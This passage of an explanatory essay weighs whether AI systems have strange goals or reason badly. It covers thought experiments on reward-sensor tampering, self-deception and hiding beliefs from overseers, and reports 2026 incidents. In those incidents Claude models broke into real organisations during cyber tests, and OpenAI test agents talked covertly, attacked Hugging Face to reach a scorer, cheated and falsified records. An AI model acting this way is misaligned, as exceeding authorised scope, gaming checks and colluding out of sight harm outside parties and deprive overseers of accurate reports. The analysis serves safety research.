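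| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Second or third, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

For the agent that wants to reach the right-hand end, the method gives the answer most people would expect. It is less clear where the agent that wants to reach the third place should go. The method sends it to the fourth place, which is next to the right-hand end, as the third place was in the old model. But someone could reasonably argue that it should still go to the third place from the left, so two agents could agree on every fact about the corridor and still go to different places.

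Reason can rule out some translations. An agent that wanted the right-hand end, for example, would need a reason to respond to the discovery by moving to the left-hand end. But choosing among the remaining translations requires a view about which features of the old goal mattered. De Blanc's method assumes that a place's role in the whole model is what matters. This assumption is sensible, but learning that the corridor has five places doesn't make it true. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computing power for large models.

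*Natural Latents* (2025) connects this problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who pointed out that two models can make the same testable predictions but have completely different internal structures. Evidence alone may therefore not be enough to match the concepts in one model to those in the other. The paper gives mathematical conditions that guarantee a translation, and argues that different minds often have similar concepts, since people manage to understand one another. An AI might therefore easily recognise a tap or a paperclip after a revolution in physics, but it is much less clear what it should count as pleasing a spirit after it stops believing in spirits.

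Gillis (2016) argues in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* that crises like these limit how mad a powerful AI could be. He thinks an AI capable of pioneering science has to be open to changes in its values, so one firmly committed to making paperclips couldn't do the radical thinking needed for runaway growth. But an agent can completely revise its view of what metal consists of and still want paperclips. It could translate its goal into the new view in whatever way preserves the most of it, as de Blanc's agent does. Gillis is right that the goal may change when several translations fit equally well, but nothing in this process pushes it towards anything people would consider sane.

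### Faking evidence about one's own goal

An agent that is unsure what its goal is may have a reason to settle on the version that is easiest to achieve. Everitt and Hutter show this with a chess program that learns from rewards what its makers want. The program thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is worth −1, which is the true value, and a one-third chance that losing is worth 1. It can lose or reach a neutral result, which is worth 0 in both cases. Losing has an expected value of −1/3, so the program should avoid it.

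But the program can also lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. If its learning rule treats this report as honest evidence, it will become certain that its makers wanted it to lose. It foresees this, calculates that losing with a rigged sensor is worth 1, and chooses to do it. The program has then deliberately given itself a false belief about what its makers want. Its official goal is to do what they want, but Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent of this design always makes the same choices as one whose goal is simply reward. If its makers made it certain beforehand of what they really want, losing with a rigged sensor would no longer look attractive, so the program has a reason to avoid finding out.

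They solve this by forbidding actions that the agent can expect to shift its beliefs about its goal in a particular direction. Opening the fridge may show you that there is milk inside, but deciding to open it shouldn't make you any more confident that there is. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes breaks this rule. Under the rule, the chess program again values losing at −1/3 and avoids it. The proof covers only an agent that takes a single action, and extending it to agents that act repeatedly was an open problem when they wrote.

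### When others can read the agent's mind

A false belief could also be useful because of how others respond to it. Suppose two AIs run the water supplies of neighbouring cities and can read each other's beliefs. The second AI considers threatening to close a shared pipeline unless the first gives up 10 units of water. The first knows that a closure would be disastrous for its city, so it would give in. If it falsely believed that a closure would be harmless, it would refuse. The second AI would know this and probably wouldn't make the threat. If there is a 10% chance that it closes the pipeline anyway, and the first city would then lose 50 units, the average loss with the false belief is 5 units, compared with 10 if the first AI knows the truth.

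The first AI might therefore decide to delete what it knows about the pipeline and replace it with the false belief. This decision serves the goal its makers intended, which is to keep its city supplied. But afterwards the AI needs to protect the false belief from evidence, since its own flow meters show how much water comes through the pipeline. By the definition used so far, it has rationally made itself deluded. Correcting the belief would make the AI better informed but would also make it give in to threats, so before the change it might ask its engineers not to correct the belief.

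The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of the plan. The false belief could lead the AI to neglect repairs to the pipeline or to store too little water. The AI can't safely leave itself a note on how to restore the truth later, because the other AI could read the note and wait. The false belief also has to survive the AI's attempts to make sense of what it knows. Engineers would face the same difficulty in preserving the belief that 222 + 222 = 555.

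In many cases a commitment would work just as well. The AI could change itself so that it never gives in to threats, while still knowing how much a closure would hurt it. The other AI would see that threats were useless. If it closed the pipeline anyway, the first AI's refusal to give in might look as senseless as Agent C's behaviour, but there would be no false belief to correct.

A commitment is no substitute for a belief if other people care about the belief itself. Suppose a company can read its AIs' minds and shuts down any AI that doubts the safety of its dam. If the dam is unsafe, an AI that wants to keep running has a reason to make itself believe the dam is safe, and the company will end up favouring AIs that are wrong. A superintelligence might escape this pressure by hiding its real opinion where the company can't read it, but it would then be deceiving the company instead of itself.

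## Telling strange goals from bad reasoning

Suppose engineers find a city's taps dry and know that the AI closed the valves, but not why. It may have wanted the city empty, like Agent A, or believed that the water was poisoned, like Agent B. The difference matters because evidence that the water is safe could correct a mistaken belief but wouldn't change a hostile goal. However long the engineers watch the AI's behaviour, they may never be able to tell which explanation is right unless they also assume something about how it reasons or what it wants.

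### Any goal fits any behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved a version of this for human beings. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers what people want from what they do. Such programs usually assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. If a man keeps missing trains because he always packs too late, such a program would infer that he wants to miss them.

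Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the agent wants it. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and contains all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so more watching can't teach it anything. It only has to work out which planner and which reward function produced the behaviour.

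An AI's behavior alone can't show whether it has strange goals or reasons badly. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner could ignore the reward function and output the policy. An AI that closes the valves could therefore have any goal, as long as its planning is flawed in a way that leads from that goal to closing the valves.

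A harmful goal pursued rationally is especially hard to tell apart from a good goal pursued with reversed reasoning. Suppose that one AI wants the city empty, so it values closing the valves at 1 and leaving them open at −1. Its planner is rational, so it picks the higher number and closes the valves. A second AI wants people to stay, so its values are reversed, but its planner always picks the lowest number. It closes the valves too. The two reversals cancel out in every situation, so the second AI always does exactly what the first one does, even though it wants to help the residents.

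These are two of at least four explanations that fit the same behaviour:

| What the AI wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| An empty city | Picks whatever works best |
| A full city | Picks whatever works worst |
| Nothing in particular | Ignores its goals and follows a fixed policy |
| To do exactly what it does, for its own sake | Picks whatever it wants most at that moment |

The difference between the first two would matter if the engineers could edit the AI's goal. If they gave the rational AI the goal of keeping people in the city, it would open the valves. The other AI already has that goal, and they would have to give it the opposite goal to make it behave well.

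Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result with Hume's point about "is" and "ought". Facts about what an agent does don't imply anything about what it wants without a further premise about how well it plans.

A wrong guess about an agent's reward function can also lead to a much worse result for the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to the case of a helper who acts on an agent's behalf without knowing its reward function. They show that, whatever the helper does, there is some possible reward function by which the result falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

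### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

An AI that is perfectly wrong about everything sounds contrived, and people normally reject contrived explanations when a simpler one is available. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether preferring the simpler explanation would work here, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function.

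By this measure, the perfectly wrong AI is about as simple as the rational one, because a program that describes the rational AI needs only a short extra instruction to reverse the AI's goal and planner.

The last two explanations in the table are even shorter. Any explanation of an agent contains enough information to reproduce its policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. "It follows this policy and wants nothing" and "it wants to do whatever this policy says" each add almost nothing to that description. Both are therefore close to the shortest explanations possible, although neither tells us anything useful about the agent.

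The true explanation of a person is probably much longer. It would have to include how strong each of the person's biases is in each situation, and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to separate mistakes from preferences, which people disagree about how to do. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which participants heard an argument and changed their minds about which choice was rational.

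They argue for this last step but label it a conjecture. Proving it would require a formal definition of a reasonable explanation, and anyone who had one would have largely solved the problem already. The result also depends on the programming language, as AIXI's prior does. But in any language where "reverse this" or "pick the highest" is easy to write, the absurd explanations stay short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't seem to remove them either.

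A superintelligence's behavior might be easier to explain than a person's. If it planned almost perfectly and wanted only paperclips, the true explanation would need no long list of biases and might be one of the shortest. But an equally short explanation would fit the same behavior, namely that the AI hates paperclips and always does the worst thing for its own goal.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. When someone trips on a kerb and swears, nobody supposes that he wanted to fall. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few simple "normative assumptions" of this kind, combined with data, would be enough to tell a person's goals from their mistakes.

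### Beliefs that act like values

Assuming good planning would not solve the problem, because an odd belief can have the same effects as an odd value even when the planning is perfect. If engineers knew that an AI always chose the action with the best expected result, they could rule out the perfectly wrong AI. But Armstrong and Mindermann's planner includes false beliefs along with bad planning, so the AI's beliefs could still be false.

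Suppose that shutting off the water does 10 units of harm whether or not it is poisoned, because people go without. Leaving poisoned water on does 100 units of harm, and leaving clean water on does none. Agent 1 thinks there is a 50% chance that the water is poisoned, and uses these harm figures unchanged. Agent 2 thinks the chance is only 1%, but it multiplies all harm by 50 if the water is poisoned and by about 0.505 if it is clean.

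| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of poison | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Weight if poisoned | 1 | 50 |
| Weight if clean | 1 | about 0.505 |
| Shut off | 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−10) = −10 | 0.01 × 50 × (−10) + 0.99 × 0.505 × (−10) = −10 |
| Leave on | 0.5 × (−100) = −50 | 0.01 × 50 × (−100) = −50 |

Both agents shut off the water. Agent 1 does it because it overestimates the chance of poison. Agent 2 is almost sure that the water is fine, but cares far more about what happens if it isn't. Their scores match because each calculation multiplies a world's probability by its weight, and only the product affects the result. For both agents, that product is 0.5 in the poisoned world and in the clean one.

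The engineers then run a test that never raises a false alarm but misses poison one time in ten, and it finds none. By Bayes' rule, Agent 1's estimate falls from 50% to about 9%. Leaving the water on now scores about −9.1 and shutting it off still scores −10, so Agent 1 opens the valves. Agent 2's estimate falls from 1% to about 0.1%. Leaving the water on now scores about −5.05 and shutting it off about −5.55, so Agent 2 opens the valves too. Both of Agent 2's scores are about 0.555 times Agent 1's, so the two agents rank the options in the same order.

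The two agents will also agree after any other evidence, because evidence shifts the odds between the two worlds by the same factor for both agents and doesn't change the weights. In simpler cases, showing an AI evidence and watching how it reacts separates a misunderstanding from indifference, but here it tells the two agents apart no better than the valves did.

Betting doesn't help tell the agents apart either, because both would regard an even-money bet on whether the water was poisoned as exactly fair. Suppose the engineers offered a reward for accurate probabilities, designed so that an ordinary person would do best by reporting their real estimate. Agent 2 would still report 50%, because it cares so much about its reward in the poisoned world that reporting its real estimate of 1% looks like a bad gamble. The engineers would hear the true figure only if Agent 2 had some other reason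 to be honest.

The extreme case matters most for delusion. An agent that is certain of poisoning scores shutting off at −10 and leaving on at −100. So does an agent that puts poisoning at 1%, multiplies losses in poisoned worlds by 100 and ignores clean worlds. Tests that find clean water will never persuade either agent to open the valves. The first has a belief that nothing can change, like Agent B. The second updates its beliefs perfectly and after enough tests is as sure as anyone that the water is clean, but it doesn't care what happens in that case. In the same way, someone could redescribe the agent with a dogmatic prior as one that knows that opening its valve is almost certainly harmless and cares only about the worlds where opening it is punished.

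We can rule all of this out by assuming that how much an outcome matters does not depend on which world is actual. For example, a household without water would suffer equally whether the water was poisoned or clean. The AI's choices would then reveal its probabilities. The engineers could increase the harm from a shutdown until the AI was indifferent between its options. If that happened at 50, they could conclude that it put the chance of poisoning at 50%. Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, from 1954, needs an assumption of this kind to derive a person's probabilities from their preferences.

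The assumption is sensible, and Agent 2, which gives the same hardship 99 times as much weight in one world as in the other, is very strange. But the assumption concerns values, so we can't confirm it by watching the agent, and it doesn't hold for some sane people. The economist Robert Aumann gave Savage an example in a 1971 letter. A man's wife needs an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He might rather bet $100 on her survival than on a coin toss, because the money would mean little to him if she died. Someone who applied the assumption to him would wrongly conclude that he thought she would probably survive.

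### Davidson's principle of charity

The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that we can't make sense of someone as having beliefs without assuming that they are to some extent rational. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), he asked how someone could learn to understand a stranger's language from scratch. The interpreter can see which sentences the stranger accepts, and when. But whether the stranger accepts a sentence depends on both what he believes and what the sentence means. If he usually accepts a sentence when it rains but once accepts it under a clear sky, he may be wrong about the weather, or the sentence may not be about rain.

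Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that the stranger is mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards, and to interpret the stranger's words accordingly. He thought interpreters had to assume this, because if no interpretation makes a creature's beliefs largely true and consistent, there is no reason to say that it has beliefs.

On this view, a false belief makes sense only against a background of true ones. To believe that a city's water is poisoned, an AI has to know roughly what water is, that people drink it and that poison harms them. If it also thought that water was a kind of music and that poison was good for children, we could doubt that it had any belief about the city's water. So a superintelligence could have some delusions, but it couldn't be deluded about nearly everything.

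The principle of charity also rules out an AI that loves the residents but is always wrong about how to help them, because nothing it does gives anyone a reason to call its attitude love. If an AI behaves in every respect as if it wants the city empty, Davidson would say that it does want that.

The principle of charity is less helpful for choosing between Agent A and Agent B. In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson wrote that we try to find a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". When an AI shuts off clean water, the engineers can't see it as both believing truths and loving the good. They can assume its beliefs are true, which makes its goal look hostile, or assume its goal is good, which makes it look deluded. Its other actions may favour one interpretation. For example, an AI that also sent bottled water to every house would probably mean well. But this reasoning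 assumes that the AI's goals are fairly ordinary, which is the point in dispute.

Critics have objected that charity sometimes leads us to interpret people as right when they are obviously wrong. Richard Grandy, in *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), imagined someone who arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of him is holding a martini glass of water and isn't a philosopher. The only man drinking a martini is out in the garden, and he is a philosopher. An interpreter who wanted to make the remark true would take it to be about the man in the garden, whom the newcomer has never seen. Grandy proposed that we should instead expect people to have the beliefs, including the mistakes, that we would have in their place. This works well for party guests but would be much harder to apply to an artificial mind, because we don't know which mistakes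 to expect from it.

Delusions are another difficulty for the principle of charity. Doctors understood the young woman who believed she was dead, although this belief clashed with others she held. Bortolotti argues in *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs* (2009) that delusions can be real beliefs and that having beliefs doesn't require rationality. A follower of Davidson could answer that doctors could understand the young woman because most of her other beliefs were ordinary. This answer defends a mild version of charity, which requires a mind to be rational on the whole but still allows a good deal of madness.

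A third problem is specific to minds cleverer than ours. Davidson's interpreter judges what is true by their own standards. A superintelligence might believe many true things that seem absurd to us, as modern physics would have seemed to a scholar in 1600. An interpreter who applied the principle of charity too confidently could mistake its insights for errors, or reinterpret its words to fit what people already believed.

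### Looking inside

If behaviour isn't enough, investigators can examine how an agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She could fold, but she calls, matching his bet so that they compare cards.

She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a lot, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These explanations give her opposite goals and opposite beliefs about who will win, but both lead her to call. If we could read the procedure she follows, we might be able to tell which is right. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above half, she is playing for money. If it estimates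 the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below half, she is after Bob.

This works only if the parts of the procedure are labeled correctly. A quantity called "chance of winning" might measure the chance of losing. Engineers who found the number 0.01 inside Agent 2 would also have to establish that it was a probability.

Many current AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and investigators can often read it. This reasoning is far more informative than a system's behaviour alone. But the system produces the written reasoning too, so investigators who use it as evidence must also assume that the words have roughly their usual meanings and that the reasons the system writes down are the ones that affect what it does. In the summer of 2026, investigators relied on both assumptions to explain why AI agents had attacked real organisations during tests.

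### Three incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that three Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which this happened. Each test gave the model a fictional scenario and instructions to break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, called a flag. The instructions said that everything was simulated and that the model had no internet access. In fact, the model did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the tests.

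For most of each run, the models took the real systems for part of the exercise. At first this was a reasonable mistake. They had been told that they were in a simulation, and such tests often contain realistic details. The models differed in how they responded when signs appeared that the targets were real:

| Model | Runs | What it concluded about the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | It was real | Continued |
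| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It was simulated, after some doubt | Continued |
| An internal research model | 1 | It was real | Stopped |

The research model is the clearest case. It stopped on its own when it worked out that its target had no connection with the exercise, which suggests that a false belief had caused its earlier behaviour. However, Anthropic says the model went further before stopping than the company would want.

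Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for its secure connections. It also took the systems' date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged them. When outside systems reacted to its actions, it assumed they were scripted characters in the exercise, and it never corrected its belief that it was in a simulation.

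Mythos 5 resembles Agent B here, which had an explanation ready for every clean sample. But Mythos 5's testers had told it that its false belief was true, so it was right to start out fairly confident. Its reasoning looks bad because its later reasons were poor and it never reconsidered the belief. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just a test.

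A less charitable interpretation is that Mythos 5 wanted the flag and reached the conclusion that let it carry on. The attack alone can't rule this out, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a model values getting the flag at 1 and counts harming a real company as a loss of 100. It should go ahead only if it puts the chance that the company is real below 1%. If it counts the harm as a loss of only 2, it should go ahead at any chance below 50%. A model that cares a lot about the harm but is almost certain it is in a simulation would therefore do the same thing as one that cares little and has serious doubts. The assumption that separated Agents 1 and 2 can't settle this case as easily, because it is sensible to care less about breaking into a company that doesn't exist. Mythos 5's written objection to a real attack favours the interpretation that it cared about the harm, if the objection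 had any influence on what it did.

Opus 4.7 is harder to excuse. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop. Anthropic's explanations differ slightly. In its description of the incident, Anthropic says that in two of the runs the model decided the real company must be part of the exercise. In its later analysis, it says that this assumption explains every run in which a model recognised a real system and kept going. If the later analysis is right, Opus 4.7 had a false belief about what it was allowed to attack. If the assumption explains only two of the runs, then in the other two Opus 4.7 knew the company was real and continued without believing it was part of the exercise, which looks more like indifference.

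Anthropic saw "no evidence" that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, based on the transcripts, including the models' written reasoning. The transcripts do seem to rule out such a goal. But a model can also be misaligned by giving too much weight to its assigned task and too little to who gets hurt, and the evidence doesn't clearly exclude that for Opus 4.7. Anthropic was also judging its own products, though it said it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems.

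### The attack on Hugging Face

Earlier in July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to find out why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

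About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. Each had to break into a particular program through a particular weakness, but this was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

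Unlike most of the Claude models, these agents didn't think that their target was part of the test. Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that they were doing something unintended. None of the agents in those transcripts concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one agent wrote. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. One agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. The sample was small, but a mistake about the target doesn't seem to explain what the agents did.

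The agents wanted to pass their tests, and most hoped that Hugging Face's systems would reveal how the automatic scorer worked. The investigators had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive each. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 were interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60%, and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

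But the agents did have a false belief about the scorer. They had already found a way to work out the correct answer to any task. They didn't simply submit these answers, because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had got the answer the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

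The attack therefore depended on both a bad goal and a false belief. If the agents had learned the truth about the scorer, most of them would have lost their main reason to attack Hugging Face, but they would presumably still have cheated. They had got the false belief from the paper that describes the test, so it was an ordinary error and not a delusion.

Some of what they did next is hard to classify. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them but hoped to find something useful. Others took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that the rest could learn from the result. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated over such an experiment, then agreed. It called the sacrifice "rational" because it thought its own prospects were probably already close to zero.

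If each agent wanted only its own passing score, many of these sacrifices were failures of instrumental rationality, like those of Agent C. The sacrifices make sense if the agents also cared about one another's success. Wijk and colleagues describe them as altruism towards peers, and some agents used that word too. But the agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and the investigation didn't cover whether this explained their behaviour. These explanations combine planner and reward differently, but all of them fit what the agents did.

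The written reasoning suggests altruism, but the investigators warn that their analysis of it had weaknesses. There was far too much for three people to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and label the motives. They spot-checked some of the results but didn't have time to inspect the motive labels closely. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. It also often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI limited how much of the raw reasoning they could publish, so parts of it are only paraphrased.

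There is some reason to trust the agents' written reasoning. Many agents tried to falsify the records of their actions because they expected the scorer to read them. The investigators also looked for agents that planned to falsify their reasoning, but found no evidence that any did. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer wouldn't read it. Reasoning that an agent doesn't expect anyone to check probably reveals its motives better than reasoning written for an audience, though it may still omit some of what influenced the agent.

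A more direct method would be to change one belief and run the test again. Investigators could truthfully tell the same agents that the scorer checks only the answer, and see how many still attacked anyone. Similarly, Anthropic says that clear instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have kept its models off the internet. New instructions might change what a model cares about as well as what it believes, so the results would still need interpreting, but they would show how much of the harm came from the mistaken belief. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this with the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack.

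## Whether more capable minds are more consistent

Agent D closed a city's water valves on one run and left them open on the next, although its instructions and sensor readings were identical. According to one well-known argument, capable agents won't waver like this, because inconsistency makes them lose out on things they want. Some AI researchers suspect instead that minds become less consistent as they become more intelligent.

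### Money pumps

Suppose the AI that runs the water supply has a contract to draw water from a reservoir. It could swap this for a contract for a river or a set of wells. It prefers the reservoir to the river, the river to the wells, and the wells to the reservoir. It wants to save money too, but it would pay $1,000 to move from any of these sources to the one it prefers. A trader makes three offers:

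1. The AI can have the wells in exchange for the reservoir and $1,000. It prefers the wells, so it accepts.
2. It can have the river in exchange for the wells and $1,000. It prefers the river, so it accepts.
3. It can have the reservoir in exchange for the river and $1,000. It prefers the reservoir, so it accepts.

The AI now has the contract it started with and $3,000 less. After a hundred rounds it would have lost $300,000. Philosophers call this a money pump. Each trade made sense given the AI's own preferences, so the problem is that those preferences are inconsistent with each other.

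An AI that knew about all three offers in advance could avoid trading in a circle. It would see that if it took the river, it would then take the reservoir and end up $3,000 poorer. It prefers the wells to the reservoir, so it would accept the first offer and refuse the second. If the trader then gave up, the AI would have paid $1,000 for something it wanted. The simple pump therefore works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead, although philosophers have designed more elaborate ones for agents that do.

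A trader can exploit inconsistent beliefs in a similar way, with a set of bets called a Dutch book. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that a pipe will burst this year and also a 60% chance that it won't. It would consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the pipe bursts, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both from the trader, it pays $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1.

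Many writers on AI safety have drawn a general conclusion from examples like these:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it were maximising expected utility, it is liable to choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way.
2. Sufficiently advanced AIs won't choose dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AIs will act as if they were maximising expected utility.

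An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If this argument works, a superintelligence could still want something bizarre, like Agent A, but it would pursue that goal consistently, so it couldn't be like Agent D.

### Thornley's objection

People who make this argument often say that "coherence theorems" prove the first premise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley looked up the theorems they cite and argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them does. The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions:

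| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Independence | If it prefers X to Y, then it prefers a chance of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z) |
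| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between them |

The AI with the water contracts violates transitivity, so it can't be maximising expected utility. But the theorem isn't about money pumps, and it doesn't imply that an agent loses anything by violating one of its conditions.

Other theorems have different gaps. Dutch book arguments apply only to beliefs, so an agent with perfectly consistent probabilities could still have circular preferences among three water sources. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, which he says overlooked completeness.

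Money pumps could fill these gaps, but they are arguments that rest on debatable assumptions, not theorems. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book gives a money pump for each of the four conditions. Thornley points out that the pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so all three depend on the pump for completeness.

An agent can choose between two things even if it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them, so having to choose doesn't make its preferences complete. Thornley imagines someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they have no preference with or without the dollar, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

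The pump for completeness is meant to exploit such a gap. Someone who has the egg gets an offer to swap it for the album. They have no preference, so they might accept. They then get an offer to swap the album and a dollar for the egg. They have no preference here either, so they might accept again and end up with the egg and a dollar less.

But nothing in their preferences makes them accept the second offer. Thornley suggests that such an agent could follow a policy of never choosing something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. It turned down the egg, and it likes the egg minus a dollar less than the egg, so it keeps the album. He argues that no pump for completeness can exploit an agent with this policy. He also proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences if it knows what offers are coming, can predict its own later choices and has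 no circular preferences.

An agent with preferential gaps can make choices that a maximiser of expected utility wouldn't. Suppose the water AI has a preferential gap between the reservoir and the river, and gaining or losing $1,000 isn't enough to close it. On one run, it has the river and pays $1,000 to swap it for the reservoir. On another, it has the river and refuses to swap it for the reservoir plus $1,000. No utility function could explain both choices. An observer might take the AI for something like Agent D, but it hasn't acted against any of its preferences, and it could keep choosing this way without ever falling into a money pump.

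### What remains of the argument

One reader replied that Thornley might as well claim that "there are no voting impossibility theorems". The most famous, by the economist Kenneth Arrow, proves that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet several reasonable conditions at once. It is still a theorem about voting, even if people dispute the conditions. Thornley answered that there are no coherence theorems as other writers define them, because no theorem shows that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the claim about such agents more precisely and offers a proof that it is false in general.

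Thornley seems to be right about what the theorems prove, but the inconsistency he defends is mild. His proof assumes that the agent doesn't have circular preferences, so it doesn't apply to the AI that paid $3,000 to end up where it started. A capable agent that noticed itself losing money this way would have a good reason to change its preferences.

That reason is weaker when the losses are smaller. If nobody offers the AI the trades that would exploit its circular preferences, it loses nothing by having them and may keep them indefinitely. Finding and removing a small inconsistency may also take more resources than the inconsistency wastes. The argument makes it unlikely that a superintelligence would have inconsistencies that kept causing it large losses, but it does not rule out many smaller ones.

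### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory" that more intelligent entities tend to be less coherent. He tested it with a survey, which is also described in a later paper he co-wrote (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026, *The Hot Mess of AI*). Four people drew up lists totalling 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranking coherence were told to judge how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, and how far the entity avoided being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

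The more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The same pattern appeared separately among living creatures, AI models and institutions. No participant ranked both qualities, and Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell participants his hypothesis, so they couldn't easily have produced the result on purpose.

But the survey measured only the impressions of eleven people, who often disagreed about which entities were coherent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls the survey neat but says it doesn't give much support to Sohl-Dickstein's conclusions.

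The question about coherence also mixed having many unrelated projects with working against oneself. A commenter on a LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), points out that a thermostat's behaviour fits a single goal much better than Google's does, but this may show only that more capable things pursue more goals. Of the two, only working against oneself resembles madness, as when someone makes the same resolution every month and always abandons it.

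Another commenter there agrees that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is far more capable. Some of its departments may now work against each other, but it still achieves much more because it has far more resources. A superintelligence could likewise waste a lot of effort on internal conflict and still outperform everyone else.

### How to measure inconsistency

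Hägele and colleagues, working mainly through a fellowship programme at Anthropic, wanted to test the hypothesis on AI models without relying on people's impressions. They used a standard method of dividing error into bias and variance. Bias is how far an AI's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The total error is the square of the bias plus the variance.

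Suppose the right dose of chlorine for a city's water is 10 units, and an AI sets the dose on four separate runs. Here are four ways it could go:

| Doses on four runs | Average | Bias squared | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
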